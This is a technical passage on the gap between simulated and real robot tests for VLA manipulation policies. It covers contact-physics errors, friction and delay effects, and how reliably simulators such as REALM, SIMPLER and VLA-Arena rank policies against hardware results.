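- Surfaces can push each other apart but can't pull, and they stop pushing once they separate. If $\lambda_N$ is the push and $c_N$ the speed of separation, then $\lambda_N \ge 0$, $c_N \ge 0$ and $\lambda_N c_N = 0$.
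- Friction can't exceed the push multiplied by the friction coefficient $\mu$.
- When surfaces slide, friction acts directly against the sliding.

Suppose the gripper moves at a steady 0.25 m/s and hits a 0.3 kg mug squarely. If the mug doesn't bounce off, it reaches 0.25 m/s, which takes an impulse of $0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.075$ newton-seconds. If the physics engine applies this impulse in one 2-millisecond step, the force is 37.5 N. With a 4-millisecond step, it is about 19 N. MuJoCo, the engine that LIBERO uses, treats contact as slightly soft and spreads it over several steps. Over 20 milliseconds, the average force would be about 4 N. The mug moves off at the same speed in all three cases, so the result of a collision rule based on force depends partly on the engine's settings.

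Scenes with many contact points are much harder to compute, because the force at each point changes the motion at the others, and the engine has to work out which points will stick, slide or separate. Engines therefore relax some of the rules to save time.

| Shortcut | Engines | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Simplify the limit on friction from a cone to a pyramid | Bullet, PhysX, ODE, DART | A sliding object drifts sideways |
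| Allow a push between surfaces that are sliding but not quite touching | MuJoCo, Drake | An object slides slightly above the table |
| Treat hard surfaces as slightly soft | MuJoCo, Drake | Objects overlap under load |

Some of these errors are tiny. The gap under a sliding object is about the friction coefficient $\mu$ times the object's speed times the length of a step, or 0.25 mm for a mug sliding at 0.25 m/s with $\mu = 0.5$ and 2-millisecond steps. Objects under load can overlap by much more. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a drop test in which MuJoCo let a humanoid robot sink tens of millimetres into the floor. In *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026), a simulated hand successfully lifted and moved a sponge while sinking about 33 mm into it.

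Engines also save time by stopping the calculation early. Projected Gauss-Seidel, a common method, corrects one contact at a time and repeats until the errors are small or it reaches a limit. Le Lidec and colleagues found that it reached moderate accuracy quickly but stopped improving before it reached high accuracy in complicated scenes. It also failed when a 1,000 kg cube rested on a 1 g cube. Methods that treat all contacts together solved the cube problem, but each of their iterations takes more computation.

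Shorter steps reduce several of these errors, but halving the step doubles the number of calculations per simulated second. The step length also affects whether the engine detects a contact. If checks are 2 milliseconds apart, a hand moving at 0.25 m/s travels only 0.5 mm between them, but a drone moving at 10 m/s travels 2 cm and could pass through a thin cable undetected unless the engine also checks the path between steps.

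### Contacts that never happened

Contact errors can also make a simulated test harder than the real task. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) found many failures in which the policy put an object in a container and a simulation error then flung it out. In one rollout of RoboTwin, a benchmark built on NVIDIA's PhysX engine, a can in a basket accelerated from 0.2 to 22 m/s while the robot was not touching it.

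The cause was a fixed threshold in the engine's distance calculation, which makes it mishandle very small triangles such as those in a thin wall. Across 99 such events in one task, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm, but in the 35 episodes that the researchers traced in detail, the two shapes were a median of 15 mm apart when the step began. The can shot away because PhysX tries to remove an overlap within a single step.

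An event like this occurred in 40 of one policy's 44 failures on five container tasks. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the affected rollouts with the same actions but a limit on how fast objects could separate, the policy's success rate rose from 83.1% to 87.3%. But in new rollouts with the limit on, success on one basket task fell from 87.5% to 50%, which suggests that the limit also changed contacts the task needed. Correcting the threshold removed nearly all the false contacts in RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations.

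The bowl in the carrot test is also a thin-walled container. If the engine throws the carrot out of the bowl and the carrot hits the mug, the software may log a collision that the policy did not cause. Testers can look for this problem before running any policy by placing the carrot in the bowl at many positions and checking that it stays still.

### Friction, mass and motion after a hit

Friction under the mug affects how far it slides after the arm hits it, but not whether the arm hits it. A mug that leaves the gripper at speed $v$ slides about $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.25 m/s, it slides 3.2 cm if $\mu = 0.10$ and 0.9 cm if $\mu = 0.36$. If a wineglass stands 2 cm behind the mug, the mug hits it only in the lower-friction case.

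Those two friction values come from an attempt to reproduce 550 real tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, fitted friction, stiffness and damping separately for three engines. The best friction value was 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet, although a tilt test of the real cube gave 0.18. The fitted numbers probably compensate for other errors in each engine, so a tester can't assume they will work elsewhere. In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, for example, contact settings fitted in MuJoCo failed to reproduce a sponge grasp in PhysX.

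Even after fitting, the average position error was 13.5% of the cube's width in Drake, 14.9% in Bullet and 25.1% in MuJoCo, or about 1.4 to 2.5 cm. These engines have changed since 2021, but sudden impacts remain difficult to simulate. *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) compared three current simulators (Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton) with motion-capture recordings of real objects, using measured physical properties and default values for the other settings. No simulator was accurate throughout, and the largest errors occurred in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solids such as foam. Measuring a mug's weight and friction is therefore useful, but does not guarantee that the simulated mug will move correctly after a knock.

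### CLASH: correcting a simulator with ten real collisions

He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, correct the simulated impact itself, using only a small amount of real data. Their method has four steps:

1. They simulate 100,000 collisions between two particular shapes in MuJoCo, varying the speed, impact point, friction and damping, and train a small neural network to predict how the struck object moves afterwards.
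2. A real robot arm hits the object ten times while motion-capture cameras record the result. With the network fixed, a program adjusts the friction and damping until the predictions match as closely as possible.
3. The program then adjusts the network itself, but for only ten small training steps, so that it doesn't memorise the ten examples.
4. The finished simulator uses the network when these two shapes collide and MuJoCo for everything else.

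The researchers tested the predictions on another 100 real collisions in each setting. They also used each simulator to plan a single hit that would send a block to a chosen position, then measured how far from that position the real block stopped.

| | Semi-cylinder | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions within 10% of the real result, fitted MuJoCo | 64% | 50% | 49% |
| Predictions within 10%, network trained on ten real hits only | 42% | 42% | 36% |
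| Predictions within 10%, CLASH | 76% | 55% | 54% |
| Position error after a planned hit, MuJoCo | 2.5 cm | 2.2 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Position error after a planned hit, CLASH | 1.6 cm | 1.6 cm | 1.9 cm |

The improvement is modest, and almost half of the predictions for the square and triangle are still off by more than 10%. CLASH also barely improved the final orientation of those two blocks. The researchers suspect that the simulator models friction during turning poorly.

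The method helped more with a task that required several hits in a row. He and colleagues trained one policy in ordinary MuJoCo and another in the corrected simulator, then had each push a semi-cylinder along three routes on a real table without leaving a marked area. With the corrected simulator, successes out of 10 rose from 4 to 8 on the first route, from 2 to 5 on the second and from 1 to 5 on the third. Ten trials are too few to be sure about any one route, but the overall difference, 18 successes out of 30 compared with 7, is unlikely to be due to chance. Because they trained only one policy in each simulator, some of the difference could come from a lucky training run.

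CLASH is difficult to apply to unseen obstacles because each pair of shapes needs its own network and real collisions. A tester could use it for a few common objects, such as the gripper and a standard mug, but not for hundreds of random ones. It also improves only the prediction of what happens after contact, so it can't show whether the arm would have hit the mug.

### Motors and controllers

Most simulators assume that a motor produces the commanded force immediately. Real motors lag, gears have some play, and the manufacturer's control software may smooth or limit commands in ways that the tester can't inspect. Aljalbout and colleagues put the delay in the power electronics alone at hundreds of microseconds, in which time a robot moving at 0.25 m/s travels only about 0.1 mm. With a total lag of 50 milliseconds, it would travel 1.25 cm.

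Joints can lag by different amounts, and smoothing tends to round off corners, so the arm could cut the corner on a path that should go around the mug. If every joint lagged by the same amount, the hand would still follow the planned path, but slightly late.

A low battery can also reduce the motor force available to a drone or wheeled robot. If a robot moving at 2 m/s normally brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in 50 cm. With 10% less braking force, it needs about 56 cm, so a simulator without a battery model underestimates the stopping distance by about 6 cm.

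Testers can measure much of this without obstacles by replaying recorded commands in the simulator, as SIMPLER does. They should use the speeds and loads of the real task, because an arm that tracks commands well when empty may track them poorly when carrying a heavy pan.

### Delay while the policy computes

Suppose a policy executes eight actions at 15 per second before it uses new images, and the hand moves at 0.25 m/s. The hand travels about 13 cm in the 0.53 seconds those actions take. If someone puts a mug in its path just after the last image, the hand may cover that distance before the policy can react. A simulator reproduces this part of the delay correctly if it executes the same number of actions at the same rate.

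The sim-to-real gap comes from the time the model needs to compute its next actions. If that takes 0.2 seconds and the simulator pauses the scene, the computation takes no simulated time at all. A real robot that keeps moving on its earlier actions covers another 5 cm. In general, with $n$ actions at rate $f$, a computing time of $L$ and a hand speed of $v$, the distance from the moment of the image to the end of the resulting actions is

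$$v\left(\frac{n}{f} + L\right) = 0.25\left(\frac{8}{15} + 0.2\right) \approx 0.18 \text{ m}.$$

A robot that stops to compute doesn't travel the extra 5 cm, but any people or objects in motion keep moving. If the mug is still and visible from the start, the delay may make no difference, because the planned actions can already go around it.

RoboTwin normally pauses the scene in this way, according to *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026). The paper's modified version keeps the scene moving and releases new actions only after the delay has passed in simulated time. To choose a realistic delay, the tester has to time the model on the computer that will control the robot. The table uses figures from *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) and *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The two figures for networked setups include estimated network delays.

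| Model and computer | Delay | Extra distance at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, nearby graphics card over WiFi | 38 ms | 0.9 cm |
| π0.5, computer on the robot | 73 ms | 1.8 cm |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0, one graphics card | 80 ms | 2.0 cm |
| π0.5, as timed in *Same Path, Less Time* | 150 ms | 3.8 cm |
| SmolVLA, as timed in *Same Path, Less Time* | 206 ms | 5.2 cm |
| π0.5, distant data centre | 218 ms | 5.4 cm |

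The same model can therefore have a delay of less than 1 cm or more than 5 cm, depending on where it runs.

Wen and colleagues added such delays to LIBERO tasks with moving targets and measured success over 200 rollouts per setting. The robot paused while π0.5 computed. With a plate moving at 0.1 m/s, a 100-millisecond delay reduced success at placing a bowl on it from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at picking up a bowl from a moving support fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets were almost still, even a 200-millisecond delay changed success by only a few percentage points, so the problem would not have shown up in a test with stationary objects.

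Letting the robot move while it computes can reduce the effect of delay. At a delay of 200 milliseconds, this raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 81.5% in a task where the robot dropped an object into a moving basket. But in the bowl-placing task, which needs more precise movements, it did not reliably recover the lost success at that delay.

Wen and colleagues also ran a small test on a real arm with another VLA. Every trial with stationary targets succeeded. With a small bag moving at 0.02 m/s, raising the delay from 267 to 467 milliseconds reduced successful pick-and-place trials from three out of five to none. Five trials per setting are too few for precise rates, although longer delays also reduced success in simulation. The study measured task success, not collisions, but the same delay affects obstacle avoidance. In 0.2 seconds, a mug moving at 0.1 m/s can come 2 cm closer than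 the latest image shows.

### People and objects that move by themselves

A person can move much faster than a sliding mug. A person's hand reaching across the table at 1 m/s travels 73 cm in the 0.73 seconds of the example above, four times as far as the robot's hand. A mistake in modelling how people move can therefore matter more than any error of a few millimetres in the collision geometry.

Simulated people usually follow a fixed route or react in a few simple ways. This can make the test too hard, because a real person may step back when the arm approaches, or too easy, because a real person may reach for the carrot without warning. A policy trained with simulated people may also learn to rely on their predictable behaviour.

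Testers can film a workplace beforehand to measure how fast people move and where they reach, then use those measurements in the simulator. It is harder to predict how people will behave around the robot, since they may be more cautious at first and less careful once they are used to it. Airflow around a drone is also hard to simulate. Turbulence near a wall can push the drone sideways, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that simplified models can't fully capture such flows.

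### Harsher or milder than reality

The table shows how each difference tends to change the simulated collision rate and what a tester can measure before running obstacle trials on the robot.

| Difference | Simulated collision rate | Measurement beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Too high or too low, depending on the policy | The policy's actions on matching real and simulated images |
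| Depth on glass and thin objects | Usually too low | Missing and wrong readings on sample objects |
| Collision geometry | Too high if it fills gaps, too low if parts are missing | Distance between the simulated surface and an accurate scan |
| False contacts in the engine | Usually too high | Scenes left to settle without a policy |
| Friction and mass | Too high or too low, mainly for later collisions | Weight, a tilt test and a few real knocks |
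| Motors and controllers | Usually too low | Real and simulated motion under the same commands |
| Computing delay | Too low if the scene pauses | Time from camera image to movement |
| Safety stops missing from the simulator | Usually too high | When the real robot stops, and how far it travels first |
| People | Too high or too low | Speeds and routes, but not reactions to the robot |

The tester can combine the measured distances into a safety allowance. Suppose the real arm strays up to 1 cm from its simulated path, and the mug's position is accurate to 0.5 cm and its surface to 0.3 cm. If all three errors bring the arm and mug closer together, the clearance can shrink by up to 1.8 cm. The tester can then treat any simulated run in which the arm comes within 1.8 cm of the mug as uncertain, even if the simulator logged no collision. For a moving mug, the allowance must also include the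 distance it could travel during any delay that the simulator leaves out. The allowance works only if the policy chooses the same route in simulation and on the robot, so it won't help if the policy fails to detect a drinking glass on the robot.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the overall collision rate. Suppose a policy collides in 15 of 100 scenes both in simulation and on the real robot, but only ten of those scenes are the same. The simulated collision rate is correct, but a developer who tries to fix the 15 simulated failures will work on five scenes where the real robot doesn't collide and won't know about five others where it does.

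## Whether simulated scores rank policies as hardware does

A simulator that gives the wrong collision rate can still be useful if it ranks policies correctly. Researchers have therefore compared simulated and real rankings, sometimes in scenes that differ from the training data. The studies below rank policies by task success or progress, not by collision rate.

### Three simulators and one robot

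Developers usually check their own simulator on tasks they chose themselves. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) instead compares three simulators against the same set of real trials. The three are SIMPLER; VLA-Arena, a benchmark that runs on the MuJoCo physics engine; and REALM (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025), which runs on NVIDIA's Isaac Sim.

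The researchers tested five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks, such as picking up, turning, opening, and closing objects. They varied each task in four ways, by altering the scene's appearance, moving the object the robot had to handle, rewording the instruction, or swapping the object for an unfamiliar one. The real robot was a DROID setup, the standard arm and cameras used to record a large public dataset of the same name. Each policy had 20 simulated and five real rollouts for each variation of each task, for a total of 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts.

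To compare two rankings, the study uses Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s place in the simulated ranking and its place in the real one, and $N$ is the number of policies. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With five policies, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise correct ranking gives $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$.

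| | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, changed appearance | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Rank correlation, changed layout | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Rank correlation, reworded instruction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Rank correlation, unfamiliar object | 0.5 | not tested | 0.7 |
| Average rank correlation | 0.575 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
| Average $r$ | 0.725 | 0.402 | 0.785 |
| Average MMRV | 0.060 | 0.128 | 0.030 |

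REALM has the best averages, but a developer who only wanted the best policy would have chosen the same one using VLA-Arena. Both simulators ranked π0.5 first under all four kinds of change, which was correct for three of them.

The layout results are the most relevant to obstacles because a moved object forces the arm to take a new path. These are the four rankings, from best to worst.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
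|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 | π0-FAST | GR00T N1.6 |
| REALM | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | π0 | π0-FAST | GR00T N1.6 |
| VLA-Arena | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 | π0-FAST |
| SIMPLER | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | π0 | π0-FAST |

REALM reversed only one pair, π0 and GR00T N1.7. Its MMRV for layout was 0.008, so the five policies' rank violations add up to 0.04, or 0.02 for each of the two. Their real success rates therefore differed by about 2 percentage points, which is roughly one of the 45 real rollouts each policy had with changed layouts. VLA-Arena reversed the same pair and also π0-FAST and GR00T N1.6, and its MMRV of 0.016 implies that the second pair also differed by about 2 points. With one or two more real successes for GR00T N1.6, VLA-Arena would have had the rank correlation of 0.9 and REALM the 0.8.

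If a policy succeeds in 18 of 45 independent hardware rollouts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 26% to 56%. The ranking measured on hardware is therefore uncertain, and even a perfect simulator might not reproduce it. With only five policies, a random ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.9 or more with the hardware ranking about one time in 24.

SIMPLER's errors are harder to attribute to chance. Its MMRV for reworded instructions was 0.226, so it must have reversed the order of at least one pair of policies whose real success rates differed by more than 22 points. The average $r$ in its developers' own validation was 0.924, but that validation used older policies, other robots and other tasks. SIMPLER also provides only one camera view, whereas the DROID versions of these policies normally use a wrist camera as well. A good validation result may not carry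 over to a new robot or a new generation of policies.

The three simulators didn't use identical objects, which could also have affected the rankings. The researchers tested this on the least well matched task, putting a banana in a box, by replacing the banana in REALM with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber. Success rates changed, but the ranking of the policies did not. They conclude that a simulator's realism matters more than an exact match between objects. The evidence is one task with six fairly similar long objects, so it doesn't show what would happen with a mug or a cable. The researchers also warn against reading the results as a definitive ranking of the simulators.

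None of the four changes adds an obstacle. REALM's original layout test kept the target in place and varied the other objects on the table. The researchers replaced it because a policy could pass by replaying a memorised path. The new test better measures whether the policy can find its target, but the 0.9 is no direct evidence about objects that the arm should avoid.

### What REALM aligns and changes

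Earlier simulated benchmarks, such as *The Colosseum* (2024), also varied the scene to test robustness. Sedlacek and colleagues say these benchmarks lacked either realistic images or a simulated arm that moves like a real one. REALM aims to provide both for the DROID robot.

To match the arm's motion, Sedlacek and colleagues rebuilt the real robot's controller in the simulator. This left 14 unknown values, two for each of the arm's seven joints. One is the joint's friction, and the other is its armature, the resistance to acceleration that comes from the motor. They replayed three real recordings and searched for the values that minimise

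$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \lVert q^{\text{real}}_{i,t} - q^{\text{sim}}_{i,t} \rVert^2,$$

where $q_{i,t}$ lists the seven joint angles at step $t$ of recording $i$. SIMPLER matches the gripper's position and orientation instead. The difference matters around obstacles, because an arm with seven joints can hold its gripper in one place with its elbow in many different positions. Matching every joint also puts the forearm in the right place, at least for movements like those in the three recordings.

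REALM doesn't adjust its images to match photographs of a particular scene. Sedlacek and colleagues checked whether the rendering was realistic enough by running π0 on a real and a simulated video of the same movement and comparing how it weighted different parts of the images. The similarity was 0.85 out of 1, which is encouraging but hard to interpret without the value for two unrelated scenes.

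The benchmark has ten tasks, more than 3,500 objects and 15 kinds of change. Four affect only the camera images (blur and contrast, lighting, camera position and extra objects). Five reword the instruction, for example by describing an object's use instead of naming it. The other six require a different movement, for example because the target is heavier, in a new place or of a kind missing from the training data.

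A rollout earns partial credit for each stage it completes. Putting a carrot in a bowl has five equally weighted stages: reaching the carrot, grasping it, lifting it, bringing it close to the bowl and getting it inside. As in the PolaRiS study, knocking over a mug on the way doesn't lower the score.

Sedlacek and colleagues ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated rollouts in their laboratory and a digital cousin of it, using three VLAs, seven tasks and five kinds of change. They report strong correlations, with $p < 0.001$ throughout, and simulated scores close to the real ones. This is better evidence than a correct ranking alone, because it suggests that the scores are also at about the right level. However, it comes from one laboratory scene and only three models.

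In the main benchmark, extra objects on the table had the third-largest effect on progress, after unfamiliar targets and moved targets. Lighting and blur had the smallest effects. Sedlacek and colleagues measure each effect as the root mean square of the change in average progress over 30 combinations of model and task, with 25 rollouts each. Chance differences between averages make this measure positive even when a change does nothing. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, chance alone would produce an effect of about 0.10, and the reported effects of all four visual changes are at least 0.12. The large effects are probably real, but the smallest may be mostly noise.

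### Do the same changes cause the failures?

A simulator could rank policies correctly and still mislead a developer about what to fix. If new layouts cause most failures in simulation but new objects cause most failures on the robot, the developer will collect the wrong training data. The 2026 comparison therefore also measures how sensitive each policy is to each change. If $S_d$ is a policy's success rate under change $d$, its sensitivity is

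$$I_d = \frac{S_{\max} - S_d}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}},$$

where $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are its best and worst success rates across the changes. Suppose a policy succeeds 60% of the time with a changed appearance, 50% with a reworded instruction, 35% with a new layout and 20% with an unfamiliar object. Its sensitivities are 0, 0.25, 0.625 and 1. These are the study's averages over the five policies.

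| | Appearance | Instruction | Layout | Unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.008 | 0.241 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.473 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.297 |
| SIMPLER | 0.540 | 0.340 | 0.670 | not tested |

Only REALM ranks all four changes in the same order as the real robot tests. In VLA-Arena, new layouts lowered every policy's performance the most, and unfamiliar objects lowered it much less. But each simulator used its own set of unfamiliar objects, so VLA-Arena's may have been easier to handle.

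Across policies and changes, REALM's sensitivities correlated with the real ones at 0.875. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the formula gives each policy one sensitivity of 0 and another of 1. In both REALM and the real trials, the 0 almost always went to appearance and the 1 to unfamiliar objects, so ten of the 20 points lie at or very near two opposite corners of the graph. Even if the simulated and real values of the other ten were unrelated, spread around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, $r$ would still be about 0.74. The measure also doesn't show how far a policy's score fell, because a drop from 60% to 55% gets the same maximum sensitivity as a drop from 60% to zero.

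The simulators that ranked policies better also reproduced the pattern of failures better. The researchers conclude that simulators should be designed so that policies fail in them as they do on the robot. This principle is sensible, but three simulators are too few to establish a relationship between ranking policies well and reproducing their failures.

Li and colleagues asked a similar question about SIMPLER in 2024, using versions of RT-1 trained with and without artificially altered images. They found that changes in the scene affected the policies similarly in simulation and on the real robot.

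### Light fine-tuning in the simulator

A policy trained on real images may do badly in a simulator only because the simulated images look unfamiliar. In the 2026 comparison, each policy was therefore trained a little more in REALM and tested again. With ten simulated demonstrations per task, the simulated scores agreed better with the real results on every measure.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
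| Rank correlation between policies | 0.700 | 0.875 |
| $r$ between policies | 0.785 | 0.878 |
| MMRV | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| $r$ between sensitivities | 0.875 | 0.970 |
| Average error in sensitivity | 0.110 | 0.041 |

Extra training on five demonstrations per task improved several measures. With twenty, the simulated scores still ranked the policies reasonably well, but the policies' sensitivities matched the real ones less well than with no extra training. The researchers suspect that the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks and so reacted less to changes such as a reworded instruction. In PolaRiS, longer training also made agreement worse.

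This step is meant to make the scores more informative, and it doesn't always raise them. The π models did worse at stacking cubes afterwards. The 0.875 is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers found ten to be the best number using the same real trials they report. A tester with a different simulator would need real trials to find the right number.

As with PolaRiS, the extra training could also change how the policy treats obstacles. For example, if the demonstrations all follow a path across an empty table, the policy may learn that path and stop reacting to a mug in the way.

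### Rankings in cluttered scenes

In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) tested five policies on picking up an object surrounded by others, which is closer to an obstacle test than anything in the comparison above. Simulated and real success rates correlated at $r = 0.79$, and the policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on hardware.

Each policy had 1,000 simulated episodes, but all five together had only 295 real ones, or about 59 each if evenly divided. Guru and colleagues ran one policy, MolmoAct2, on their own robot. They added episodes from RoboArena, a benchmark that several institutions share, keeping only scenes with medium or heavy clutter. They don't describe the real scenes as copies of the simulated ones, so the trials are not paired.

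With five policies, an approximate 95% interval for a correlation of 0.79 runs from −0.30 to 0.99. The exact match between the simulated and real rankings is stronger evidence, since a random ranking would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching. But the top two policies, DreamZero and MolmoAct2, succeeded in 18.0% and 17.2% of simulated episodes, a difference well within the margin of error, so their correct order was partly luck.

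A rollout here counts as a success if the gripper lifts the right object, even if the arm sweeps a mug off the table first. Guru and colleagues labeled 26 of 611 simulated rollouts as collisions with clutter, but that label covered only rollouts in which the arm was going for the right object and failed because of the collision. They also ran a planning program to confirm that every scene was solvable, but the program didn't avoid collisions and sometimes knocked things over, so some scenes may have no safe path.

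The same study shows how much a simulated score can depend on the judge. Guru and colleagues asked several vision-language models to classify the 611 rollouts from still images, and compared the answers with their own labels. The robot had succeeded in 15% of the rollouts, but Gemini 3.1 classified 32% as successes and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 only 3%. Gemini 3.1 was also right more often about DreamZero's rollouts (63%) than about MolmoAct2's (44%). Uneven errors like these can change a ranking even when the simulation is accurate. This is a particular risk for video models, which often rely on such judges.

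### When the gap differs between policies

A simulator can change the ranking of policies if it lowers some scores more than others, such as one by 20 points and another by 5. Lowering every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Zhou and colleagues, who built the automated test cells called AutoEval, found this problem when comparing SIMPLER with their robots. The gap between simulation and reality affected some policies more than others, so the two rankings were inconsistent. Two of the researchers, Karl Pertsch and Sergey Levine, had also worked on SIMPLER.

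The automated hardware tests agreed closely with tests run by people, and were a better guide to those results than SIMPLER or validation error, which measures how well a policy predicts the actions in recorded demonstrations. SIMPLER's experiments suggest one reason the gap between simulated and hardware scores differs between policies. Recolouring the simulated arm affected Octo-Base far more than RT-1-X. A developer therefore can't measure the gap for one policy and use it to correct the others' scores.

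### What a good correlation can hide

Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 70% and 50% of simulated rollouts, but in 60%, 40% and 20% of real ones. The points lie on a straight line and the order is right, so $r = 1$ and MMRV = 0, yet every simulated score is 30 points too high. A developer who requires at least 50% success would approve all three based on simulation, although only the first meets the requirement on the robot. Simulated collision rates of 2%, 6% and 10% would also give $r = 1$ and MMRV = 0 if the real rates were 12%, 16% and 20%. The average difference between simulated and real scores shows this error, so testers should report it alongside $r$ and MMRV.

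MMRV can also look good when the ranking is entirely wrong. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 42%, 40% and 38%, and the simulator reverses their order. The largest differences in real success rate between each policy and one it is misranked against are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.04. Their mean gives an MMRV of 0.033, close to REALM's average of 0.030. This low value correctly reflects how little harm choosing the wrong policy would do, but it isn't evidence that the simulator can tell policies apart.

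With only a few policies, a high correlation can easily arise by chance. The table shows the value of $r$ that unrelated, normally distributed scores would reach or exceed one time in 20.

| Number of policies | $r$ reached by chance one time in 20 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.38 |

One very weak policy can inflate $r$ further. In this invented example, the simulator ranks the four good policies mostly in the wrong order but correctly gives E a very low score.

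| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% |
| B | 55% | 45% |
| C | 50% | 60% |
| D | 45% | 55% |
| E | 5% | 5% |

For A to D alone, $r$ is −0.60. Adding E raises it to 0.90, because E is so far from the others that the best-fit line runs from E to the middle of the group. The rank correlation rises less, from −0.60 to 0.20. MMRV improves slightly, from 0.125 to 0.10, because E has no rank violation and adds a zero to the average. A developer rarely needs a simulator to reject E, and this one would mislead anyone choosing among the other four, because it tends to reverse their order.

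Combining tasks can have a similar effect. Suppose that on hardware, policy A succeeds 80% of the time on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, while policy B succeeds 70% and 10% of the time. If the simulator gives A 70% and 10%, and B 80% and 20%, it ranks the policies wrongly on both tasks. Yet $r$ across the four pairs of scores is still 0.95, because the simulator gets the difference between the tasks right. REALM's validation had only three policies, so a $p$-value below 0.001 must come from combining results across tasks and changes. Part of that agreement may therefore reflect differences in task difficulty rather than in policy quality.

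### Ten policies in RoboDojo

In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a real example of extreme policies raising a correlation. Their benchmark has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, all for two-armed robots. They tested 30 policies in simulation and ten of those on hardware, with 180 real trials each. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit.

| Policy | Simulated score | Real score |
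|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 11.4 | 22.9 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 2.5 | 12.0 |
| GalaxeaVLA | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| X-VLA | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| π0 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| StarVLA-α | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| DM0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Chen and colleagues describe the simulation and hardware rankings as only partly aligned but don't give a correlation. The correlation calculated from their scores depends heavily on three policies.

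| Policies included | $r$ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Without Spirit v1.5 and DM0 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Without π0.5 as well | −0.18 | −0.21 |

Removing the best and worst policies narrows the range of scores, which lowers the correlation in most datasets. Even so, the calculation shows that the simulator identified the strongest policy and the two weakest but did not usefully rank the seven in between. A tester can check any published correlation by leaving out one policy at a time and seeing how much the result changes.

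The simulated and real rankings may differ for reasons other than poor simulation. Chen and colleagues chose different tasks for the two settings because they wanted the real trials to test things the simulator can't. They also trained each model separately on simulated and real demonstrations, so the table compares two versions of each model rather than one policy tested in both settings. The simulated tasks use one type of robot, and the real ones use three.

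Random variation explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. When Chen and colleagues repeated the real tests three times for three of the policies, the overall score had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. The order of GR00T N1.7 and π0, which are 0.1 points apart, is therefore not meaningful. But the simulator also reversed the order of InternVLA-A1 and StarVLA-α, which are almost 8 points apart.

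All 13 of InternVLA-A1's real successes came from three of the 18 tasks: stacking bowls, standing bottles upright and storing things in a safe. It might have ranked much lower with different real tasks. But it came second on hardware, and a developer who tried only the best five of these ten policies from simulation on the robot would have missed it.

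## Obstacle trials on real robots, and how they correct simulated estimates

Testers have to run a real robot among real obstacles to find out how far a simulated collision rate is from the real one. Many published hardware tests with unfamiliar obstacles include only a few dozen runs, too few to measure a collision rate precisely. But if testers also simulate the same scenes, a small set of hardware trials can correct an estimate based on thousands of simulated trials.

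### Running the hardware test

The tester draws scenes at random from the same distribution as the simulated test, then builds them. In the carrot test, each draw gives positions for the carrot, the bowl and the mug. The tester can match these positions by overlaying the simulator's picture of the starting scene on the live camera view and moving the real objects until the two line up. The tester should build the awkward scenes too, because leaving them out would make the hardware sample easier than the simulated one.

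Testers should also run the trials in random order. Batteries run down, motors warm up and daylight changes, so a policy that always runs in the afternoon may do worse because of these changes. To compare two policies, testers can run both in each scene and toss a coin to decide which goes first.

Soft or cheap obstacles limit the damage from collisions. A foam mug with a printed surface can look much like a china one to the camera, so it fairly tests whether the arm touches the mug. But the trial won't show how far a china mug would slide, because foam is lighter, or whether it would break.

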